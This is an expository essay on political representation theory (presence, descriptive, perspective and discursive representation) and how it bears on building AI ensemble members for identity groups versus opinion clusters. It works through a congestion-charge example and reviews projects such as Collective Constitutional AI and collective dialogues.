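An ensemble member can describe a group accurately without having any claim to speak for it, just as a pollster who knows how women vote is not their representative. Political theorists have long disagreed about what gives someone that claim. Some hold that a group needs representatives who share its experience, which favours identity-based groups. Others hold that an assembly should represent positions, regardless of who voices them, which is closer to the idea behind opinion clusters. Both sides had human representatives in mind, so their arguments only partly apply to ensembles.

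### The politics of presence

In 1861, John Stuart Mill wanted parliament to include minority opinions in proportion to their support, but he did not care whether its members came from different occupations or classes. Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, calls this a *politics of ideas*. She argues that fair representation also requires a *politics of presence*, in which people from groups such as women and ethnic minorities sit in the assembly themselves.

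Phillips's argument depends on how much freedom representatives have. Voters expect them to use their own judgement as well as carry out an approved programme, and judgement draws on experience. An assembly whose members nearly all come from one social group will therefore tend to make skewed decisions. If representatives only carried out the programme, it would hardly matter whether they were men or women. Phillips thinks a well-informed agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests, but finds it much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. She considers it paternalistic to make policy for a historically excluded group without its members.

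The usual objection to group representation is that it encourages *essentialism*, the assumption that everyone in a group shares some defining nature. Women disagree about a wide range of issues, and many people reject the labels that others give them. Phillips accepts both points, but replies that people can suffer disadvantage as women, or as members of a racial minority, without agreeing about anything, and that a theory that recognizes only individuals can't describe or correct that disadvantage.

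Phillips also raises the harder problem that presence doesn't guarantee accountability. In the 1997 British election, the share of women in parliament rose from just over 9% to just over 18%, mainly because of affirmative action by the Labour Party. The new Labour government then decided to end special benefits for single parents. The new women MPs had stood as Labour candidates and had no mandate from women to defy the party, though one might have expected them to resist. New Zealand's Maori seats avoid this problem because voters on a separate Maori roll elect their members, but Phillips thinks such representatives may end up confined to their group's affairs.

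Ensemble members also differ in how much freedom they have. A member that only reports how its people voted resembles a politician bound by a mandate, and it needs no experience of its own. A member that answers a new question has to do something like exercising judgement, which is where Phillips thinks experience matters most. But a model trained on a community's text hasn't lived that community's life, even if it has processed thousands of accounts of, say, losing a job during pregnancy. Her argument therefore gives little support to replacing women's involvement with a synthetic member for women, and more to having women help build the member and check its answers.

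In a 2023 interview with Asenbaum, Phillips says that presence and ideas "are not exclusive alternatives". She also says that she would no longer treat gender, race and multiculturalism in separate chapters, as she did in her 1995 book, because forms of disadvantage intersect. An ensemble with one member for women and another for ethnic minorities has the same weakness, since it also treats gender and race separately.

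### When likeness is worth its costs

*Descriptive representation* means being represented by someone like oneself, in background and experience as well as in visible traits. Mansbridge (1999) answers the question in her title, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, with "a contingent yes". Descriptive representation has drawbacks, the greatest of which is essentialism, and she thinks they are worth accepting only in certain circumstances.

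She starts from two jobs that an assembly does, which are settling conflicts of interest by vote and deliberating about what a problem is and what would solve it. A right-handed politician can represent left-handers well in the first job, provided that they can vote the politician out. In deliberation, someone who has lived with the problem has an advantage. An ensemble that sets out several views for a reader is closer to deliberation, since it doesn't decide anything. In theory, that strengthens the case for members based on identity.

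Mansbridge identifies four contexts in which descriptive representation helps most. The last column of the table applies them to ensembles.

| Context | What a representative from the group adds | What an ensemble member could add |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust between groups | Easier and more open communication | Little, unless people from the group trust it |
| Interests that nobody has clearly formulated | Noticing a problem and reacting as constituents would | Something, if people have written about similar experiences |
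| A history of exclusion from power | Visible proof that people like this can govern | Nothing |
| Low legitimacy among the group | A feeling of being present when decisions are made | Probably little |

Her example of distrust is the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of sex equality in the US Constitution. Senator Birch Bayh, a man sympathetic to the cause, suggested wording based on an existing amendment. The activists rejected it as too weak, and uncertainty about their own wording later helped defeat the amendment in the states. Mansbridge believes a powerful woman senator might have persuaded them, or might have reached a better-considered decision with them. An AI ensemble member offering Bayh's wording "as a woman" wouldn't have earned the trust that such a senator might have.

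Distrust also varies among groups. Mansbridge cites research in which Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black, while a similar study found no such effect for women.

The second context matters most for comparing identities with clusters. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill. The amendment would have renewed a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. The issue had not been on the political agenda, and Mansbridge thinks the amendment would otherwise have passed unnoticed. A consultation held beforehand would probably not have included a statement about the patent, so no cluster would have had a recorded view on it. Someone who knew Moseley-Braun's background could still have predicted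 her reaction.

A language model playing a Black senator might also object to the flag, because many people have written about what it means to them. The model would have less writing to draw on if nobody had yet described the grievance. An identity-based ensemble member is therefore most useful on questions that people have already written about but that are new to politics.

Critics answer that no one can predict what a representative will do from their likeness to voters. The political scientist Carol Swain concluded from her research on Congress that electing more Black members would not necessarily do more for Black people's tangible interests. Mansbridge calls this kind of objection "incontrovertible", which is why she says yes only under certain conditions. She adds that likeness can make voters less watchful. One Black member of Congress told Swain that his performance got little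 scrutiny because Black voters were loyal. Readers might similarly trust an answer labelled "Black voters" more than its evidence justifies.

Dropping identities also has risks. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes* describes scholars as having to choose between essentializing women and reinforcing male dominance. Occhipinti and colleagues found that a model with no assigned identity isn't neutral either, so designers face a similar choice.

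Mansbridge argues that a group should have a voice when its perspective bears on the decision, as left-handers' does on the design of surgical instruments. This is her answer to sceptics, who often treat the question of which groups to include as unanswerable and ask why redheads or left-handers shouldn't have seats too. She also wants several representatives per group, since one can't express the group's internal disagreements. *Contingent Yes Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) adds that the effort people put into descriptive representation should vary with need. That is a reason to choose an ensemble's identities question by question rather than use a fixed panel.

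### Shared questions without shared conclusions

In a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), translated into Portuguese as *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguishes three things a representative might represent. An *interest* is something that affects a person's prospects or goals. An *opinion* is a judgement about what should happen, together with the principles and priorities behind it. A *social perspective* is the experience, background knowledge and questions from which people in a certain social position start thinking about an issue. People who share a perspective can still reach opposite opinions.

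In the congestion charge example, two taxi drivers both know how long a cab stands in traffic on a Friday evening, and both want to know who pays when a passenger asks to cross the boundary. One supports the charge because it would clear the roads, and the other opposes it because fares would rise. A survey would record only their disagreement, but Young's distinction also captures the knowledge and the question they share.

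*Social Difference as a Political Resource*, another chapter of the book, explains that when people in different positions share their experiences, they correct the biases of whoever defined the problem, and the public learns more about a policy's likely effects. These benefits don't depend on each group having a single opinion.

In Young's account, people can share a perspective without sharing opinions. So even if gender or age accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in people's opinions, as the earlier sections suggest, people of the same gender or age may still share a perspective. An ensemble member representing taxi drivers would then do better to raise the question about the boundary than to report that taxi drivers oppose the charge. Persona prompts that ask for a survey answer leave out the perspective, which is what Young thinks people in a similar position share.

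It is hard to find out what a perspective contains. A designer can compare predicted percentages with a survey, but has no equally simple way to check whether a list of questions comes from taxi drivers' experience. Young infers perspectives from social structure, assuming that people in similar positions have similar ones. That assumption can fail within an occupation. If most of the available text comes from drivers who own their cabs, the member will raise owners' questions on behalf of drivers who rent. *Radical Pluralization* makes this criticism more generally, arguing that including people by identity makes them submit to whichever identity dominates their group.

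### Representing discourses

The singer Bono claims to represent Africa, though he says himself that nobody elected him to. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) argue in *Discursive Representation* that his claim still makes some sense if he represents a *discourse* about Africa instead of its people. They define a discourse as a shared set of concepts and assumptions for making sense of an issue, such as market liberalism or sustainable development. It includes ideas about what exists, who can act, what motivates them and how they are related, along with typical metaphors.

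They give several reasons for representing discourses. Good decisions need criticism from every relevant direction, however few people take each one, so seats needn't be proportional to support. Even a view that nobody holds can help. They suggest that the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, who argued against proposed saints, served this purpose. Individuals are also divided within themselves. A government employee may prefer one party on moral grounds but vote for another that won't cut her job. Her vote reflects only her fear of losing the job, while a chamber of discourses would hear both concerns. Finally, an issue usually involves far fewer discourses than a parliament has members, so representatives of every discourse could fit around one table.

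Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest using Q methodology, in which participants rank statements, and choosing as representatives the people whose rankings come closest to each shared pattern. An earlier study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses, one of which favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. Two people each scored 60 for agreement with that discourse, where 100 would be perfect agreement. One was a student who called herself a nonpartisan atheist, and the other was a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. A designer looking for supporters of autocracy by demographic group would have had little reason to pick either.

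An obvious worry is that this hands power to the social scientists who run the analysis. Dryzek and Niemeyer recognize the danger and propose several checks:

- The statements should come from ordinary political language and cover as much of the debate as possible.
- The people chosen should read a plain summary of the discourse and say whether it describes them.
- Everyone who scores highly on a discourse could choose its representative together.
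- Representatives may change their minds, but they must justify the change in terms that make sense within the discourse they started from.

The last check replaces the threat of losing an election. An environmentalist who switches from talking about nature's intrinsic value to talking about its economic benefits would fail this check unless she could explain the shift to other environmentalists in their own terms.

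Phillips's argument is a strong reply to the case for representing discourses. A chamber could contain every discourse about poverty and nobody who has been poor. Its members might debate a wide range of views, but they would still be deciding for people whose lives they know only from descriptions. Dryzek and Niemeyer don't claim that representing discourses is always better than representing individuals. They see it as an addition to existing institutions that is most useful where elections are impractical, such as in international organizations.

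Discursive representation suits ensembles better than presence does, because it doesn't require the representative to have lived through anything. It also fits Overton pluralism, since neither gives views space in proportion to their support. A designer could apply the last check by asking people who hold the discourse whether a member's answer on a new topic follows from it. But Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish discourses from opinions on particular issues and from coalitions whose members favour the same policy for different reasons, and a cluster of similar votes could be any of the three.

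### Chosen values and unchosen traits

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by the characteristics of a group they never chose to join. Their ethical argument for value profiles draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. People don't choose the country they are born in or the economic opportunities they grow up with, but they can, to some extent, choose their values.

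This argument is stronger against members based on age or ethnicity than against members based on party, since people choose their party, and some choose their religion. But even for unchosen traits, it doesn't account for the experiences that make people want those traits represented. Someone who has faced discrimination because of her race chose neither, yet the experience may matter more to her than any value she would list. Sorensen and colleagues themselves want to keep collecting demographic data, partly to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

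The argument also requires people to endorse the profile or cluster that represents them, and a computed one doesn't have that endorsement. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several different values could explain the same ratings, and that the model may choose one arbitrarily. They propose letting people read and edit their profiles, or write them from scratch. A profile that its owner has corrected has an advantage over a demographic label, but one she has never seen is just another guess about her. It may also be unwelcome, because she may prefer to keep her values private.

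### Two residents who vote alike

Suppose a parent and a bus driver take part in the traffic consultation. They agree that the city should charge drivers and that the centre has too many cars, and they both reject free driving and support night buses. The parent wants the charge because her son has asthma, and the bus driver wants it because traffic makes his bus late. Their rows in the vote matrix are identical, so any method that uses only these votes must treat them the same.

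The city then proposes to exempt electric cars. The parent is in favour because electric cars have no exhaust fumes. The bus driver is against it because an electric car takes up as much road as any other. Suppose that of the 38 residents who want the charge, 20 reason like the parent and 18 like the driver. A member that states the cluster's most common view will support the exemption and omit the other 18 residents' view. If it reports the 20–18 split instead, it will be accurate, but readers won't learn why people who seemed to agree are now divided.

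The cluster also doesn't show what would change its members' minds. If nearly every car became electric, the parent would lose her main reason for supporting the charge, while the driver would keep his. Dryzek and Niemeyer regard agreement for different reasons as a perfectly good outcome of deliberation, provided participants understand and respect each other's reasons. The two residents don't meet that condition, because they were grouped as agreeing before either had heard the other's reason.

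One extra statement may not separate the parent from the driver. If the parent agrees that fumes are the main problem and the driver disagrees, the squared distance between their rows rises from 0 to (1 − (−1))² = 4. Each still differs from a typical opponent of the charge on three statements, a squared distance of 12, so a division into two groups would probably keep the parent and the driver together. To separate them, the organizer would need several statements about reasons. Alternatively, the organizer could ask people why they voted as they did and give the member both answers.

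An ensemble with a member for bus drivers might have caught the difference in this case, but only because the driver's reason came from his job. Two bus drivers can also support the charge for different reasons, and grouping them by occupation would hide that difference just as the votes did.

### Authorisation and the ability to object

Representatives normally need *authorisation*, meaning that the people they represent have given them the right to speak, as voters do when they elect politicians. The people who wrote the articles and forum posts behind a community model never agreed to let it speak for them, and agreeing with a statement in a consultation doesn't authorise a model to answer other questions. Neither unit gets authorisation from its data alone, although an organisation could give it by approving an ensemble member built in its name.

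Identity-based groups and opinion clusters differ more in whether anyone can object afterwards to being misrepresented. If an ensemble member labelled "Catholic teaching" misstates the church's position, the church can publish a correction, and a political party can do the same if a member misquotes its manifesto. Women have no official body, but any woman who reads an answer attributed to women knows that it is about people like her, and women's organizations can complain publicly.

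A cluster has no spokesperson and usually no name that the people in it would recognize. Some Polis participants may notice which group they are in on the map, but the groups can change with the next votes. Someone who voted on 20 statements last spring won't know that an ensemble now has a member based partly on her votes. If that member's output includes a claim that her group wants to spend the revenue from the charge on new roads, she has no reason to think the claim is about her.

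A designer can give the people in a cluster some ability to object by staying in touch with them, if they consent, and showing them the ensemble member's description and a sample of its answers. This takes time, and their approval of a sample doesn't extend to everything the member may generate later. Until they have seen the description and sample, "a summary of how 38 residents voted" is a more accurate label than "the view of residents who want the charge".

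## Designs that use both units

A designer can use different units at different stages. Identity groups help the designer decide whom to invite before anyone votes and check at the end whether the result suits some groups worse than others. In between, opinion clusters help the designer decide which views get a member. The organizers of the traffic consultation could recruit 60 urban and 40 rural residents, build one member for each position on the charge, and then ask rural supporters whether they recognize themselves in member A. Several existing projects combine the units in similar ways, although most of them aimed to find common ground rather than build an ensemble.

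### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write the principles for training a language model. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but couldn't balance the sample by race because the recruitment company's tools didn't cover it. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and voted in a modified version of Polis on the 275 that remained after moderation. Polis's usual method grouped participants by their votes alone and produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

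To choose the principles, the researchers ranked statements by Polis's group-informed consensus score:

GIC = Πᵢ (1 + aᵢ) ÷ (2 + nᵢ)

Here nᵢ people in group i voted on the statement and aᵢ of them agreed. The score is the product of the agreement rates that Polis estimates for each group. A small group that firmly opposes a statement can therefore keep the statement's score low, however popular it is in other groups.

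Huang and colleagues went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the principles Anthropic had written for its own models. The cut-off score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees, or if one group is unanimous and about 72% of the other agrees.

They then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's, and used identity groups to evaluate them. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability. But its answers to political survey questions matched those of every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely. The researchers think this happened because the model declined to answer more often,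 as the public's principles emphasize impartiality.

For an ensemble, the selection rule is a bigger concern than the refusals. A statement that one cluster loves and the other rejects can't reach a score of 0.723, so the principles exclude whatever divides the clusters. An ensemble designer would want to use the same votes to assign the divisive statements to separate members and put the high-scoring ones in every member's prompt.

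### The lowest approval in any group

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used demographic groups where Huang and colleagues used clusters. They wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars. In a *collective dialogue*, participants answer an open question and vote on a sample of each other's answers, and software predicts the votes they didn't cast. The researchers ranked the answers by their lowest approval in any demographic group:

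lowest approval = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

where pᵢ is the share of group i that agrees. GPT-4 turned the top answers into draft rules, which experts and then more members of the public helped to revise. Finally, about 1,000 people voted on each set of guidelines. Overall support was between 75% and 81%. Across 19 groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education or party, the lowest support was between 70% and 75%. Even the vaccine guidelines had the support of 72% of Republicans, compared with 87% of Democrats.

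The product and the minimum can rank statements differently. The product shrinks as the number of groups grows, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable. If every group approves at 80%, the product is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The minimum doesn't have this problem, but it depends only on approval in the least favourable group. It therefore ranks a statement with 60% approval in all three groups above one with 59%, 95% and 95%.

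Konya and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest a weighted average of the groups' approval, in which group i has the weight

wᵢ = exp(α(b − pᵢ)) × sᵢ^β

where b is the lowest approval and sᵢ is the group's share of the population. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives ordinary overall approval. Setting β to 0 and making α very large gives the minimum, and values in between are compromises. The formula works equally well for demographic groups and for clusters, so it leaves open the choice of unit, which can matter more than the choice of formula.

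### Two statements and two winners

Suppose the 100 residents vote on two more statements. Statement 1 is "Money from the charge should pay for more buses", and statement 2 is "City residents should have first claim on parking in the centre."

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 residents | 62% | 63% |
| Urban (60) | 60% | 90% |
| Rural (40) | 65% | 22.5% |
| Position A, wants the charge (38) | 84% | 76% |
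| Position B, rejects it (38) | 24% | 55% |
| Position C, wants rebates (24) | 88% | 54% |
| Lowest approval by residence | 60% | 22.5% |
| Lowest approval by position | 24% | 54% |
| Group-informed consensus by residence | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Group-informed consensus by position | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The two statements are almost equally popular overall. Town and country residents agree on statement 1 but are split on statement 2, while the two sides of the argument about the charge agree on statement 2 but are split on statement 1. Whichever formula the designer uses, statement 1 wins if people are grouped by residence, and statement 2 wins if they are grouped by position on the charge. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* warns that the score "can vary significantly" with the groups chosen.

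In an ensemble with one member per position, a designer who added the best-scoring statement to every prompt would add statement 2. All three members would then endorse a parking rule that 31 of the 40 rural residents don't support. The designer couldn't see this problem in the cluster scores, which is the practical reason for checking results by identity even when the members represent clusters.

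A design that checks both units also has to define what counts as passing. With a threshold of 50%, each of the two statements passes for one unit and fails for the other. Neither gets through if a statement must pass for both units, and both get through if one is enough.

### Accepting either, then voting again

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes dialogues among more than 100 peacebuilders, held between April and July 2024, first within their own communities and then jointly. A statement made the initial shortlist if its approval was high enough in every demographic group, or if it did well in the Community Notes model, which uses an axis learned from the votes instead of demographic groups.

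The second route guarded against having too many identities. A statement might bridge the main divide and still fail because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one age group or religious subgroup would dislike it. A longer shortlist did little harm, since participants voted on the final wording themselves, with no AI predictions. All ten statements published from the joint dialogue had at least 84% agreement in each community, and the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages ranked first among those addressed to world leaders. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, so these figures don't describe Israelis or Palestinians in general.

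The researchers also noticed that people on different sides agree more easily on bland statements than on concrete ones. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored each statement in four Polis datasets by its approval in whichever of the two opinion groups approved of it less, and found that ambiguous statements did no better than clear ones, and sometimes worse. This offers some reassurance, but a statement such as "buses should be safe" is clear but bland, so a designer still has to read the winning statements.

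### Groups defined by a position

In two projects from 2026, researchers grouped people by their positions to evaluate AI answers. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) picked one survey question for each of 20 contested issues in the United States and assigned participants to a side by their answers rather than by party. The 7,434 participants each rated four AI responses. To find the response with *maximum equal approval*, the researchers first removed any response if another had higher approval from one side without having lower approval from the other. From the rest, they chose the response with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

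The type of response that most often ranked highest had one short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs. An ensemble with two members, one for each position, would produce roughly the same thing. The two sides' approval of this type of response differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of it was, on average, less than 10% below their approval of a response that argued entirely for their own side.

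This is encouraging for position-based members, though issues with only two sides are the easy case. On the congestion charge, a single for-or-against question would place the 24 residents who want rebates on one side or the other, and a response that ignored rebates could still score well. Stray and colleagues fairly object that OvertonBench's score can only rise as an answer includes more perspectives, whereas in practice adding one group's view may annoy another group or make the answer too long to read.

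*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts OvertonBench's measure to AI agents that act as lawmakers. It groups the agents into factions and calculates coverage, the share of factions that feel represented by a proposed compromise of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). In its example, a text satisfies two factions, one with five agents and one with four, but not two other factions with two agents each. Coverage is 0.5, although nine of the 13 agents are in satisfied factions.

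The table shows where each of the main projects used identities and where it used opinions.

| Project | Recruitment | Groups used for scoring | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Age, gender, income, region | Two vote clusters | Social bias and match with ideological groups |
| Konya and colleagues, AI guidelines | Balanced to the US census | Demographic groups | Lowest support in 19 demographic groups |
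| Konya and colleagues, peacebuilders | Three communities | Demographic groups and an axis learned from votes | Lowest support in the three communities |
| Stray and colleagues | US adults online | Side taken on each issue | Approval on each side |

### A combined procedure

An ensemble designer can use *stratified recruitment*, which means setting a quota for each identity group. OvertonBench did this with census traits and political party. A quota can also exceed a group's share of the population. If taxi drivers are 1% of the area's adults, a random sample of 400 will include about four, too few to form a cluster. The organizers could instead make 40 of the 400 participants taxi drivers. When they report how common each view is, they would give each driver a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1. They should probably run the clustering with and without these weights, because 40 drivers can reveal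 a view that few people hold but can also skew the clusters towards taxi questions.

Next, the designer clusters the votes without using identities. Gelauff describes how Polis can do this with "meta-statements", such as "I currently own a cat". Participants vote on them like any other statement, but Polis ignores them when it forms groups. A traffic consultation could include meta-statements such as "I live in the city" and "I drive for a living".

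The designer then tabulates the clusters by identity. Pew Research Center's 2017 political typology is a good model. It groups Americans by their attitudes and then gives each group's makeup. For example, 67% of its "Core Conservatives" were men, and only 25% of its "Country First Conservatives" were under 50. Readers can easily mistake the share of a cluster that has some identity for the share of people with that identity who are in the cluster. In the congestion charge example, 79% of the people who want the charge are urban, but only 50% of urban residents want it. A member's label should make clear which of the two figures it gives.

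The table can also show where a cluster needs splitting. Of the 38 residents who want the charge, 20 care mainly about fumes and 18 about delays. Suppose the designer breaks these reasons down by residence:

| Main reason for wanting the charge | Urban | Rural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fumes | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Delays | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| All | 30 | 8 | 38 |

Rural supporters nearly all want faster journeys, perhaps because they spend longer in traffic and don't breathe the city's air at night. A shared starting point like this is close to what Young calls a social perspective. Grouping supporters by residence reveals the difference in their reasons, but any split of the cluster should be by reason rather than residence, because 11 urban residents also care mainly about delays. Splitting by reason gives one member for the 20 and another for the 18. This is worth doing if the reasons lead to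 different answers on questions the ensemble will be asked, as they did with the exemption for electric cars.

Organizers can form these smaller groups without another round of k-means. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* points out that they can define groups by people's responses to a few hand-picked statements, which here would be statements about reasons. Organizers can also have people who voted alike talk to each other. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a project in which organizers sorted participants into six discussion groups of six or seven according to their votes on more than 50 proposals. The aim was to let niche views develop before the general discussion, where they tend to give way to consensus. The researchers avoided k-means because it often creates uneven groups or leaves out people with unusual votes.

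Finally, people from each cluster, and from each identity group within it, read the members' answers to new questions. Member A could satisfy all 30 of its urban supporters and none of its eight rural ones and still have 79% approval, so the designer needs to see approval by identity group as well as by cluster. Reviewers can also catch problems of meaning that don't show up in the scores. In the peacebuilding project, Israeli Jewish participants had named "the justification for the attack on October 7" as a line that the other side must not cross. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed the results together, some worried that this would forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. The facilitators agreed that people could explain the attack's causes but not call it morally right.

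### Small cells, privacy and discretion

Crossing clusters with identities quickly produces small cells. Three positions and two places of residence make six cells, and the smallest contains eight of the 100 residents. Adding gender and three age bands makes 36 cells, with fewer than three people in each on average. For their guidelines on AI assistants, Konya and colleagues made sure every demographic group had at least 100 people. Getting 100 people into the smallest of the six cells would take about 1,250 participants. At the $6 to $8 per person they spent on recruitment, that would cost $7,500 to $10,000, and each further trait would multiply the cost.

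Estimates for small groups are also noisy, and taking the minimum exaggerates the noise. At 75% support, a group of 100 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the lowest of 19 results will usually be several points below the average even if the groups don't differ. Some differences are too large to attribute to noise. On medical advice, for example, support was 80% among men and 70% among women, with roughly 500 of each.

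Merging small groups reduces the noise, but the results no longer show those groups separately. Hispanic participants made up 7% of that sample, or about 70 people in a vote of 1,000, compared with 19% in the census. Because of the merging, the published breakdown by race has only the categories White, Black and Other, and it doesn't show the ethnic group that the sample underrepresented most.

Small cells also threaten privacy. If only one rural supporter of the charge cares mainly about fumes, anyone who knows that she lives in a village and worries about fumes can find her in the table, and perhaps in the downloadable votes. In the peacebuilding project, where exposure could be dangerous, participants were anonymous and the researchers limited which demographic details they collected. They published measures such as the lowest approval in any community, but no vote percentages for individual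 communities, so outsiders can't tell which community was least happy with a statement. A city could compromise by publishing totals for large groups and letting an independent auditor see the rest.

The designer also has to decide which identities to check, and that choice can determine the outcome. Adding a group to the list can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a designer has a reason to check few identities to help a statement pass, or many to block it. Sometimes the obvious categories are wrong. Konya and colleagues treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third community because a simple division into Israelis and Palestinians would have risked marginalizing them.

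Searching for clusters to split involves the same discretion. In the table of reasons, the difference between urban and rural supporters would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which looks convincing if the designer examined only residence. A designer who tests five traits in each of three clusters will more likely than not find at least one difference at the usual 5% level even when none exists. The safest course is to publish the list of identities before voting starts, let people from the affected groups propose additions, and ask more people before creating a new member based on any difference found later.
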